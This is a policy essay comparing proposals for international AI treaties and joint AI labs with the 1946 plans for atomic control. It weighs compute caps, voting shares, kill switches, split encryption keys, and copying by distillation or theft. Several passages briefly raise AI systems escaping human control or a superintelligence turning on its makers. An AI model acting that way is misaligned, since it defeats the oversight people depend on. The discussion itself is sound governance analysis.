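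China also makes its own chips, but not yet enough to replace foreign ones. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. China would therefore struggle to lead at the frontier on its own chips for now, but Horinger's capacity is far above any cap that MIRI has in mind. It is already too late for a treaty to rely on keeping chips from China, so China would have to agree to it.

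The hardest problem for the comparison is that AI needs less and less hardware to reach a given capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. If the IAEA's 25 kg fell by a factor of three each year, the moderate guess for how fast AI training requirements fall, it would be about 300 grams after four years. Toner says that what once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

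Chips are therefore a fair equivalent of fissile material for a developer trying to build the world's most capable model, but a poor one for anyone who wants last year's model.

### What a delay is worth

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, bases her own proposal on that distinction. A policy aimed at the frontier requires monitoring only a few very large projects, and chip controls can help. Restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus, gets harder every year because the ability gets cheaper to develop while the danger stays the same. She thinks a regime for containing such an ability indefinitely would become both invasive and ineffective.

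Toner would instead treat the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Once a frontier model can do something dangerous, governments know roughly what criminals will be able to do a year or two later. They can use that time to repair the computer systems of power companies, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread, such as keeping the newest models private, because they give people more time to prepare. Better forecasts also help by letting people start sooner.

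The weakness of these measures is that they are slow. Utilities take years to replace equipment, and a new vaccine or a national stockpile also takes a long time to arrange. The Zhipu case suggests an interval of five months for cyberattacks. Toner admits that her strategy might fail if AI advances very fast, and she does not offer it for AI systems that escape human control. People can prepare for criminals with better tools, but she is much less confident that they can adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

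A cap would still be useful even if the lower tier always caught up. Copiers reproduce what somebody else has already built, so if the large countries obeyed the cap, one organisation would decide when each new ability first appeared. The time this gave the world before the lower tier caught up would depend mostly on copying. A developer who stayed at MIRI's limit and copied nothing would need about four years, at the moderate rate of improvement, to match the largest models of 2025. A developer who could query a stronger model or had stolen its weights could do it in a few months.

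If the joint lab paused to study a worrying model, the lower tier would keep closing the gap, so a five-month lead would allow a pause of five months at most. A longer pause would require the cap to hold back the copiers as well, which would bring back all the problems of lowering the cap each year.

Secrecy would lengthen the lead, since nobody can distil a model they cannot access. But hospitals, banks and power companies could not prepare for an ability they had never heard of. The lab would have to tell them early what its models could do while denying outsiders access to the models, and rivals would learn from every such warning what to aim for.

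## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

A joint lab would place the upper tier of an AI treaty in an institution that its members own together. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb.

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity producer. The only physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The other three were executives from a chemical company, an electrical manufacturer and a telephone company. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard,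 Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It proposed a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own or control every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb.

### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants first considered the plan most people had in mind, and unanimously rejected it. Under that plan, each country would keep its own atomic industry and promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that it was complying.

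Barnard and colleagues' technical objection to relying on inspection alone was that peaceful and military nuclear work share most of their steps. A reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium, so an inspector who found one would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium. By one estimate, a single gas-diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people as well as read meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good engineers would want such a dreary job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads.

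The Acheson-Lilienthal report treated the political objection to relying on inspection as even stronger. If two countries each have a legal plant that could make bomb material, each will suspect the other of cheating, however many inspectors there are, and that suspicion gives each a reason to start a secret programme.

Ownership by the Authority simplifies inspection. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. Inspectors can notice a forbidden mine much more easily than they can show that somebody is misusing a permitted one. The consultants called such a mine a "red light" because other countries could act on it without waiting for proof of misuse.

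This reasoning depended on uranium. Nobody could make atomic explosives without it, and the consultants believed that rich ores occurred only in special geological conditions, so the Authority would have a limited area to watch. They admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Toner's picture of inspectors watching everyone with a large garden expresses a similar worry about AI.

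### What the Authority would own

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turning these into a weapon. The Authority would therefore run the world's uranium mines and refineries, its enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, because the consultants reasoned that it had to learn of any new kind of bomb before a government did, or it would not know what to forbid.

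Nations and companies could do the rest. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science without limits, and run small research reactors under licence with fuel leased from the Authority. Large power stations were a marginal case. The consultants would license them if they burned "denatured" fuel, meaning plutonium or uranium-235 mixed with something that spoiled it for bombs. They estimated that a country which diverted the fuel from one such station would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Making the fuel for each kilowatt of safe power would generate about another kilowatt in the Authority's own reactors, so the Authority would own about half of the world's atomic electricity.

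Some inspection would continue in a milder form. The Authority's engineers would visit licensed plants to give technical help and would see the work being done there. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let the Authority's staff in.

Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. According to a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), it raised so many questions that within weeks General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, called leading scientists together to assess it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who look to this period for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the idea highly speculative and say that history has not borne it out. Diluted uranium-235 can't be used in bombs until it is enriched again,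 but nobody found a practical way to denature plutonium.

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and they gave the Authority the job of reviewing it. They also asked how the Authority could take back an activity that nations were already carrying on, but left the question open. A government that had built power stations under the old rule would probably have objected to their being reclassified as dangerous.

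### Plants spread among rivals

The Authority's plants would still be on national territory, and the host country could send in troops. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend itself, and expected any UN guard to be little more than a token. They wanted the charter to distribute plants and stockpiles so that no country had a decisive share. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others could take over the ones on theirs, and no country would start far behind in making bombs. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, where possible, in forms unsuitable for bombs.

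Under this arrangement, countries would deter one another by their ability to build bombs instead of by bombs they already had. It addressed a real grievance, because in 1946 the big plants were all in the United States, and other countries' only protection against them was American good intentions or a secret programme of their own.

The plan also had drawbacks. It would have given several countries dangerous plants, and people trained to run them, years before they could have built their own. A country with no plant on its territory would have gained little from the balance. An equal start would not have made everyone safe either, because a government that had planned its seizure of the plants in advance might finish its first bombs weeks or months before the others. The consultants relied on the seizure itself to warn everyone in time.

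### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and wrote his own version. In his speech on 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Baruch kept the Authority but reduced its role. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left mining and refining to private industry, and the Authority would own or manage only what was potentially dangerous to world security. It would begin with a survey of resources, including those of the Soviet Union. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their power to veto its decisions in atomic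 matters.

The consultants had been less concerned with punishment. Under their plan, a violation would warn other countries, which would then decide, alone or together, how to respond. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as enforced through openness and cooperation, which depended on the Americans and Soviets working together.

Baruch made the veto his main issue, which was probably a mistake. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto would hardly matter after a serious violation, because cooperation in the United Nations would already have broken down. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued in September that if one country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by declaring war, whatever the Council did. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to drop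 the demand.

### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counterproposal on 19 June that put disarmament first. Countries would agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that countries kept the agreement. Both would be under the Security Council, whose permanent members would keep their veto.

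| | The consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Authority surveys and takes control of uranium | Survey of resources, including Soviet ones | Ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Production may continue until a stage fixed by negotiation | Given up only in later stages | Destroyed within three months |
| Owner of dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority, with mining left to private firms | National governments |
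| Answer to cheating | Clear warning, after which other countries decide | Swift punishment without a veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The Soviet government objected to losing the veto and to having foreigners inspect its territory. It also had good reason to dislike the order of Baruch's steps. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its research had got, or how much uranium it had. Baruch's first stage would have made it reveal both, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned the survey's results and then stopped. Gromyko's plan instead put the risk on the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs without any reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was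 building some.

In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the American plan and Baruch himself before the UN General Assembly. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent. Haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the commission lasted until 1952, according to the forum essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

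### Explanations of the failure

Joseph Stalin probably intended to build a bomb whatever the Americans offered. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he was fully committed to building one after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. His role gives this account some weight, but he was speaking forty years later, and historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

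Many American officials did not want a deal either. The United States was shrinking its army and counted on the bomb to defend Europe. Officials who expected a long monopoly on the bomb saw little reason to trade it away. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and the rich uranium ore to catch up soon. Even the consultants wrote that the American position would change profoundly over five to twenty years. The first Soviet test came less than three and a half years later.

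Secrecy on both sides made agreement harder. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them things the Soviet government thought it had to hide for its own safety. Many Americans believed that the bomb depended on a single "atomic secret", so they saw sharing information as giving the bomb away. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946 probably made them more reluctant to share it. The United States was also secretly trying to corner the world's best uranium ore, and talks might have exposed this or revealed how few bombs it had, which was still fewer than twenty in 1947.

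The Acheson committee thought that the first disclosures of information might save a capable rival one year of a five-year effort. The consultants warned that if the United States released information too cautiously, the Authority might never come into being.

Domestic politics shaped the offer too. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and conservatives, and soon regretted it. At the same time, Congress was fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme. The two debates became entangled, and Republicans tended to side with the military in both. Scientists who might have improved the international plan spent much of 1946 lobbying on the domestic bill.

 

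Better politics in Washington might have produced a fairer offer, but that would not have mattered if Stalin was going to refuse any offer. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only very different circumstances could have led to an agreement. Their examples include Stalin's death in 1945 and rough equality between the United States and the Soviet Union in both conventional and nuclear forces, which would have made a balanced deal easier to reach.

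### Bargaining after the monopoly

The United States and the Soviet Union later reached something like nuclear equality. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose argument Hatz summarises, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons, became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. A freeze favours a side that has a monopoly, but once each side can destroy the other, a freeze leaves neither far ahead, and every new nuclear state is a problem for both.

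According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries, including Sweden, Australia and Germany, might have the bomb by 1973, and that its cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of what it was then. The United States and the Soviet Union became tacit partners in trying to prevent this, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

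The dates fit the argument, but the comparison is imperfect because the 1968 treaty required much less of the superpowers. Baruch's plan would eventually have taken away the American bombs and stopped the Soviet programme, while the later treaty took no weapons from either country. Mutual vulnerability helps to explain why they wanted the same thing, but keeping their weapons must also have made the treaty easier to sign.

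Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects plants that nations own, which is close to what the consultants had called hopeless. It has done better than they would have predicted, partly because it mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons and both superpowers wanted it to succeed. But its best-known failure fits their warning. Before 1991, Iraq showed inspectors its declared nuclear material while it worked on enrichment at undeclared sites.

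In both the naval and the nuclear treaty, the upper-tier states also kept forces of their own. They could risk signing because their safety did not depend on everyone else's honesty. The United States could have built more battleships if Japan had built too many, and either superpower would still have had its missiles if the other had broken its promises under the nuclear treaty.

Members of a common upper tier give up that protection. The consultants tried to replace it with plants on each country's soil, and Baruch tried to replace it with punishment by the other members. Neither would have been ready when the treaty took effect, because the plants would have taken years to build and only the United States could punish a violator with atomic weapons.

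### The order of the steps

The consultants wrote that the order of the plan's steps might decide whether countries accepted it, but would not affect whether it could work. They insisted that control of raw materials come first and left most of the remaining timetable to negotiation, including when the United States would stop making bombs. They also assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition, which a Soviet reader could take as a reason to refuse.

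On paper, the American and Soviet proposals of June 1946 both led to a world in which no country had its own atomic bombs. The governments disagreed about who would give up what first, and what each would hold in the meantime. A better timetable would probably not have persuaded Stalin, but any common institution needs a timetable that the weaker side can accept, because one side is usually ahead at the start.

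Matching each side's steps is difficult even between governments that want a deal, because some concessions are permanent. The Soviet Union could never have taken back the information revealed by a survey, whereas the United States could have rebuilt a bomb factory. The Americans would eventually have had to share their knowledge too, but only after the Soviet Union had made its disclosures. In a joint AI lab, the leading country would face this risk early, because its partners could keep any methods and weights it contributed even if the lab later broke up.

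## Proposals for a joint AI lab

Two proposals for a joint AI lab are detailed enough to examine closely. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis outlined MAGIC in 2023, and the research organisation Forethought published "Intelsat for AGI" in January 2026. Both would give one institution a monopoly on the most dangerous work, as the Atomic Development Authority would have had, but they differ on where the institution would be, who would control it and how much AI work others could still do.

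### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues describe a single site, isolated from the internet and among the most heavily guarded places on Earth. Researchers would know only their own part of the work. They would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, risk prison for leaking secrets, and promise not to join similar projects after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country, and the paper suggests Singapore for its technical expertise, stable government and good relations with both the United States and China.

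The lab would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to get the same abilities from designs whose limits people could understand in advance. Its researchers would build something stronger only after proving the previous design safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone else was about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so it would have kept other developers from training a rival to a model already on sale. The paper also suggests a second, lower threshold, above which national regulators would audit training runs but allow them. Members would keep a register of AI chips and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The United States and a few others could start by imposing the ban at home, then use those national bans as the basis for a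 treaty.

The largest gap in the plan is that it doesn't establish who would be in charge. The paper proposes no voting rules and doesn't specify who would decide whether a design was safe enough. That decision would determine whether the lab ever did more than reproduce GPT-4, and members who wanted faster progress would have good reason to dispute it.

### Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, began in 1964 as joint owner of a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had a large technical lead and could have built the system alone. But it wanted to win goodwill in developing countries during the Cold War, which a system imposed by Washington would have undermined. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every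 continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The AI version would have nine founders. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later. China could join this way but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join.

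Under Forethought's proposal, members would need the organisation's approval to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model could not do much of the work of AI research by itself. The limit is a licensing threshold, whereas MAGIC's is a ban set a thousand times lower. At the recent growth rate, the largest training runs would go from their 2025 level to 10²⁷ FLOP in under a year and a half. Forethought's limit would therefore stop developers from going much further without approval, but would not take away what they already had.

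The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The aim is to get far enough ahead that the project could slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but would accept that for more control over how it arrives. It says the specifics are almost certainly wrong. It has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because companies might solve the main safety problems for commercial reasons.

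### What the United States could decide alone

Votes in Intelsat for AGI would follow ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that respect the training limit and don't attack members. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could make these decisions alone, and nobody else could make them without it. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the contractor, setting the AI's basic values, deploying a model, releasing its weights, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. The draft does not list starting a training run as a major decision, or moving the 10²⁷ line, which it leaves to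 the organisation. As written, it would apparently let the United States lower everyone else's limit without any other votes. The United States could also order a larger run, though a safety policy that needs a supermajority might constrain that choice.

The United States would need 14.7 more percentage points to reach the two-thirds majority (66.7 percent) required for a major decision. With the support of all eight other founders, it would have 67.0 percent. The other countries would together hold 33 percent, slightly too little to block any decision on which the nine founders agreed.

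Forethought's second condition for major decisions is that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree. The five intelligence partners would therefore need at least one of the four chip countries, and any four founders could block a decision. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares of just under 1.9 percent each, the United States and five of them would have 61.4 percent of the votes and would still need about 5.3 percentage points from other voters.

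All this assumes that every share carries a vote, but companies could buy shares and would have no vote. The 10 percent for countries in good standing probably carries no votes either, at least for non-members, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. It doesn't say whether the votes that remain would be scaled up to 100 percent. If they were, the American share would be

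52 / V

where V is the percentage of shares that can vote. The United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever V was 78 or less.

| Shares that carry votes | V | US share of votes | Other eight founders | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 15.0% | No |
| All except those for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 16.7% | No |
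| All except those for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 19.5% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 22.4% | Yes |

The last row could describe the lab's first day, before it had sold any shares. The rule about founders would then be the only check on the United States, but the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits that rule, presumably by oversight.

The original Intelsat avoided the problem with a simpler rule. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed its own votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members, which meant some European support. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans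 could delay those decisions but not block them for good. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. Forethought could easily adopt a requirement for a fixed amount of outside support, which works however many votes the largest member has.

Forethought defends the American majority on the grounds that the United States would accept nothing less, and would otherwise build AGI alone or leave it to American companies. For an ally with no frontier developer of its own, a small vote is better than none. But the lab would then have five tiers, compared with three in the Washington treaty. From top to bottom, they would be: the United States, the other founders, later members, non-members in good standing, and countries that the project shuts out of all AI-related trade.

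The shares would also be temporary. Forethought's draft calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, because its members capped the American vote at 40 percent when they replaced their interim agreement in 1973. But Intelsat never controlled anything that American security depended on, since armed forces built separate satellite systems. A country that already had AGI in its own data centres would have much less reason to give up its majority.

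### Seizure by the host

The members of a joint lab would have no frontier AI of their own to fall back on. If the host country sent soldiers into the building, it might gain the only powerful model in the world.

MAGIC relies on a neutral site to prevent this. Singapore would be a less dangerous owner than a great power, but it couldn't stop a great power from taking the lab or threatening the country until it cooperated. A single site is easier to protect from theft but also easier to capture. Hausenloy and colleagues say a network of fewer than ten labs could also work, with some loss of security and control. They suggest it to allow more independent research, but it would also leave less to seize in any one place.

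Forethought worries mainly about the United States and proposes three safeguards. The first is to spread the data centres among the founding countries. Half of the computing power would still be in the United States, while the other eight countries would average about 6 percent each. If the project had three to ten times as many machines as the largest developer would otherwise own, the American half would be one and a half to five times as large as that developer's total. The consultants of 1946 wanted no country to hold a decisive share of the atomic plants, but this division would give the United States a decisive share of the computing power.

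The second safeguard is a set of kill switches that would let the leaders of every founding country disable the data centres. This is a stronger deterrent, because even a small ally could make a seizure worthless. But that ally could also shut down the whole project during an unrelated quarrel, and the host's engineers might disconnect the switches before the soldiers arrived. Forethought doubts that Washington would accept them. In a milder version, each founder would own a fixed part of the chips and could destroy only those. If ownership followed the founders' shares, the eight allies together could destroy only 15 percent of the chips.

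The third safeguard is to encrypt the weights and divide the key. Forethought mentions a method called Shamir's secret sharing, which with nine founders and a requirement of six could work like this. The project hides the key s in a formula,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

where the numbers a₁ to a₅ are random. It gives the first founder the value f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9), then deletes the formula. Any six of these values are enough to work out the whole curve, including s. Five values reveal nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through all five points. (The real method uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps the shares from leaking partial information.) The United States and its four intelligence partners would be one value short.

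This would protect a stored file very well. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to train or run a model, and a frontier lab would have models running nearly all the time. Once six founders had agreed to run a model in Texas, its usable weights would be there. Chips that decrypt data only internally might help, though the host would have physical control of them. Forethought includes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

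The founders would have one other source of power. The Dutch government, for example, could stop ASML from selling its chipmaking machines to a country that seized the lab. Forethought lists this among the threats that could persuade Washington to join, along with supplying China instead or forbidding citizens to work on American AI projects. The threat would work slowly, since existing chips would keep running for years. Canada and New Zealand have nothing comparable to withhold, but the members that do would have an independent means of retaliation, the closest thing in the design to having their own fleet.

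### Companies as contractors

Forethought proposes that the project hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The project would own the resulting models, and choosing the contractor would require a supermajority vote.

The original Intelsat also had a private manager, the American company COMSAT. Common carriers, mainly telephone companies, held half of COMSAT's shares and the public held the other half, and the US President appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed the interim agreement. It ran the system under that agreement, and completing the transfer to Intelsat's own staff took another six years after 1973.

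An AI contractor would be harder to replace than a satellite contractor. A satellite works without the engineers who built it, but a frontier lab depends on people who know why the last training run went wrong, and those people would work for the contractor. If the project changed contractors, the old one would keep that knowledge and could use it in any run below 10²⁷ FLOP. The American government could also give orders to an American contractor, regardless of how the board had voted.

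Forethought's reply is mostly about feasibility. The companies already employ the researchers, many of whom might refuse to join a government project, and the companies would find the plan more acceptable if they could invest in it. MAGIC would employ researchers itself instead of using contractors. It would attract them with exclusive access to the largest computers, though its security rules might deter many.

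*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, because every simpler arrangement has a serious fault. Companies protect their secrets less well than states do and lack adequate safeguards against misuse. A national project looks threatening to other countries, which might respond by racing. Concentrating the largest training runs at one site under several decision-makers would probably be safer, though the paper notes that experts have reached no consensus.

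### A line that is unsafe for everyone

If a model above some size is too dangerous for a country to train, it is hard to see why a joint lab should train it. Joint ownership would help if the danger were that governments would race each other or use the model as a weapon, but it would help much less if nobody could control the model, because sharing ownership does not make a model easier to control.

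Because of this objection, MIRI proposes a cap with no exception for a lab. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that maintained the limits, and its members would pay for the regular budget. Every developer would face the same cap, though two countries would have much more say over it than the rest. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status would complicate the proposal. The draft notes that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

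MIRI's researchers don't rule out a joint lab forever. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the conditions for ending the halt they propose. The paper argues that such a project would reduce the danger only indirectly, by letting its members put enough resources into safety research. It also warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member.

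MAGIC has a fairly good answer, because its researchers would have to prove each design safe before building a stronger one. Until they did, the plan would amount to a halt everywhere except at one research site. But the paper acknowledges that there is little evidence yet for the safer designs MAGIC's researchers would hope to find. It cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, but nobody has a proven substitute for today's large models.

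Intelsat for AGI is more exposed to the objection, since it would deliberately train larger models than anyone else. It argues that a lead would give the project time. Suppose the lab trained at 10²⁸ FLOP while everyone else stayed at 10²⁷ and copied nothing. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the moderate guess, the others would need about two years to catch up, or one year if the lab's runs were only three times as large. Distillation or theft could cut this to a few months. Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. That may be true, but the members would have to agree to pause while their rivals were catching up.

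### What capped countries would get

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered the lower tier help with civil nuclear power, which the IAEA could inspect. A joint AI lab would mainly offer its models' capabilities, which are much harder to separate from the capabilities an AI treaty would restrict.

Under Forethought's plan, a country in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to some of the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a share of the profits. The plan sets aside 10 percent of the profits for these countries, half to be divided equally and half by population. If every country outside the nine founders qualified, China would receive about 1 percent of the profits and a country of five million people about 0.03 percent. The United States would receive 52 percent. One percent of the profits could still be an enormous sum if the company did most of the world's work, but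 the ratio would be hard to justify to the Chinese or Indian government.

Access to the models is a more awkward problem, because a hospital's questions look much like those of someone collecting answers to train a copy of the model. A company can close a suspicious account, but a joint lab would find that harder if the customer was a government with a treaty right to ask. The lab could offer only its older models, but capped countries might already have open-weight models about as good, and would then gain little from the bargain. Better access would give a country more to gain from using the models, but also from copying them.

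MAGIC's early benefits would avoid the distillation problem. The lab would first build narrow systems for scientific problems, like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Members would receive the results after a safety check. People could learn very little about a model from a drug it designed, and sharing the formula with another country costs almost nothing. But capped countries would have little say over which problems the lab worked on, and they would also want general models for offices, schools and software. The lab is meant to provide those eventually, and distillation would then become a problem again.

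Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban but few take part in the most advanced research. The rest would have to trust the lab's account of what it was building. Forethought would give non-members a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Ukraine received a similar promise in 1994. It agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States pledged to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

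A non-member could also lose its benefits by a vote. Whether it is in good standing would be a major decision, so the nine founders could decide it among themselves. The penalty would be exclusion from all AI-related trade. A country that had rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around the lab's models would find that threat hard to resist. This dependence would help enforce the cap, but it also gives a large country good reason to refuse the arrangement at the start.

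### China and second place

China, the large country that matters most here, may refuse any arrangement of this kind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. It therefore recommends that the United States seek a deal that binds both countries, and be ready to threaten throttling to get one.

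The article is about a deal to slow both countries' development, but its argument applies even more strongly to Intelsat for AGI. China could buy all 23 percent of the shares for sale and still be unable to block a major decision, and it could never vote as a founder. The founders could also reject its application, since excluding a willing member is one of the major decisions. MAGIC might offer China a better position, because in the paper's scenario the United States and China promote it together, but the paper gives no voting rules, so China's position is unclear.

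Chinese commentary is consistent with this. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks with Washington could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. The warning is not an official negotiating position, but such accounts often indicate what the government worries about.

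The naval precedent suggests that the important question is whether second place is permanent. Japan accepted second place in 1922, when it expected to lose a building race against the United States, but only for twelve years. American shipyards made refusing Hughes's deal look worse than accepting it, which is roughly what Salib wants the threat of throttling to do now. But Japan kept a large fleet and could build more when the treaty ended. A country that had handed frontier AI to a lab controlled by its rival would start much further behind if the arrangement ended.

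### Plan A: many companies and no lab

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out a plan with no upper tier. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Companies in several countries improve their models slowly, under the same restrictions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

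Daniel Kokotajlo explains the plan, which he co-wrote, in an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would forbid the rapid acceleration that could follow once AI does its own research. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries would then catch up with the leaders. Each government would control its own companies and could check what the others were doing, and there would be no global regulator.

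The plan also covers what happens if the agreement fails. The world's computing power might grow ten- or a hundredfold while the deal lasted, so a race that restarted afterwards would be much faster than before. To prevent this, each side would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began, which would return both roughly to where they started. The two countries could install kill switches, or they could build the data centres where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory, for example with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

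This plan restores the mutual deterrence that a joint lab gives up, because each country would keep its own companies, models and engineers and could punish the other without a vote. Neither country would have to formally accept second place. A tie is a good result for the country that is behind, so China should find the plan easier to accept than either joint lab.

It would be correspondingly harder for the United States. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, says that full publication would require forcing the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the country to give up much of its lead over China. The author expects a narrower system based on outside auditors. Kokotajlo argues for American restraint on the grounds that a superintelligent AI might turn on its makers or give one person control of the government, so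 the leading country has reasons of its own to slow down. Nuclear weapons almost never endanger the country that owns them, and a president couldn't use them to become a dictator, so American officials in 1946 had no comparable reason to fear their own bombs.

Kokotajlo also thinks a small lead gives researchers far too little time to work out how to control superintelligence. They can't do it in three months, and he suspects even a decade would be too little without help from AI.

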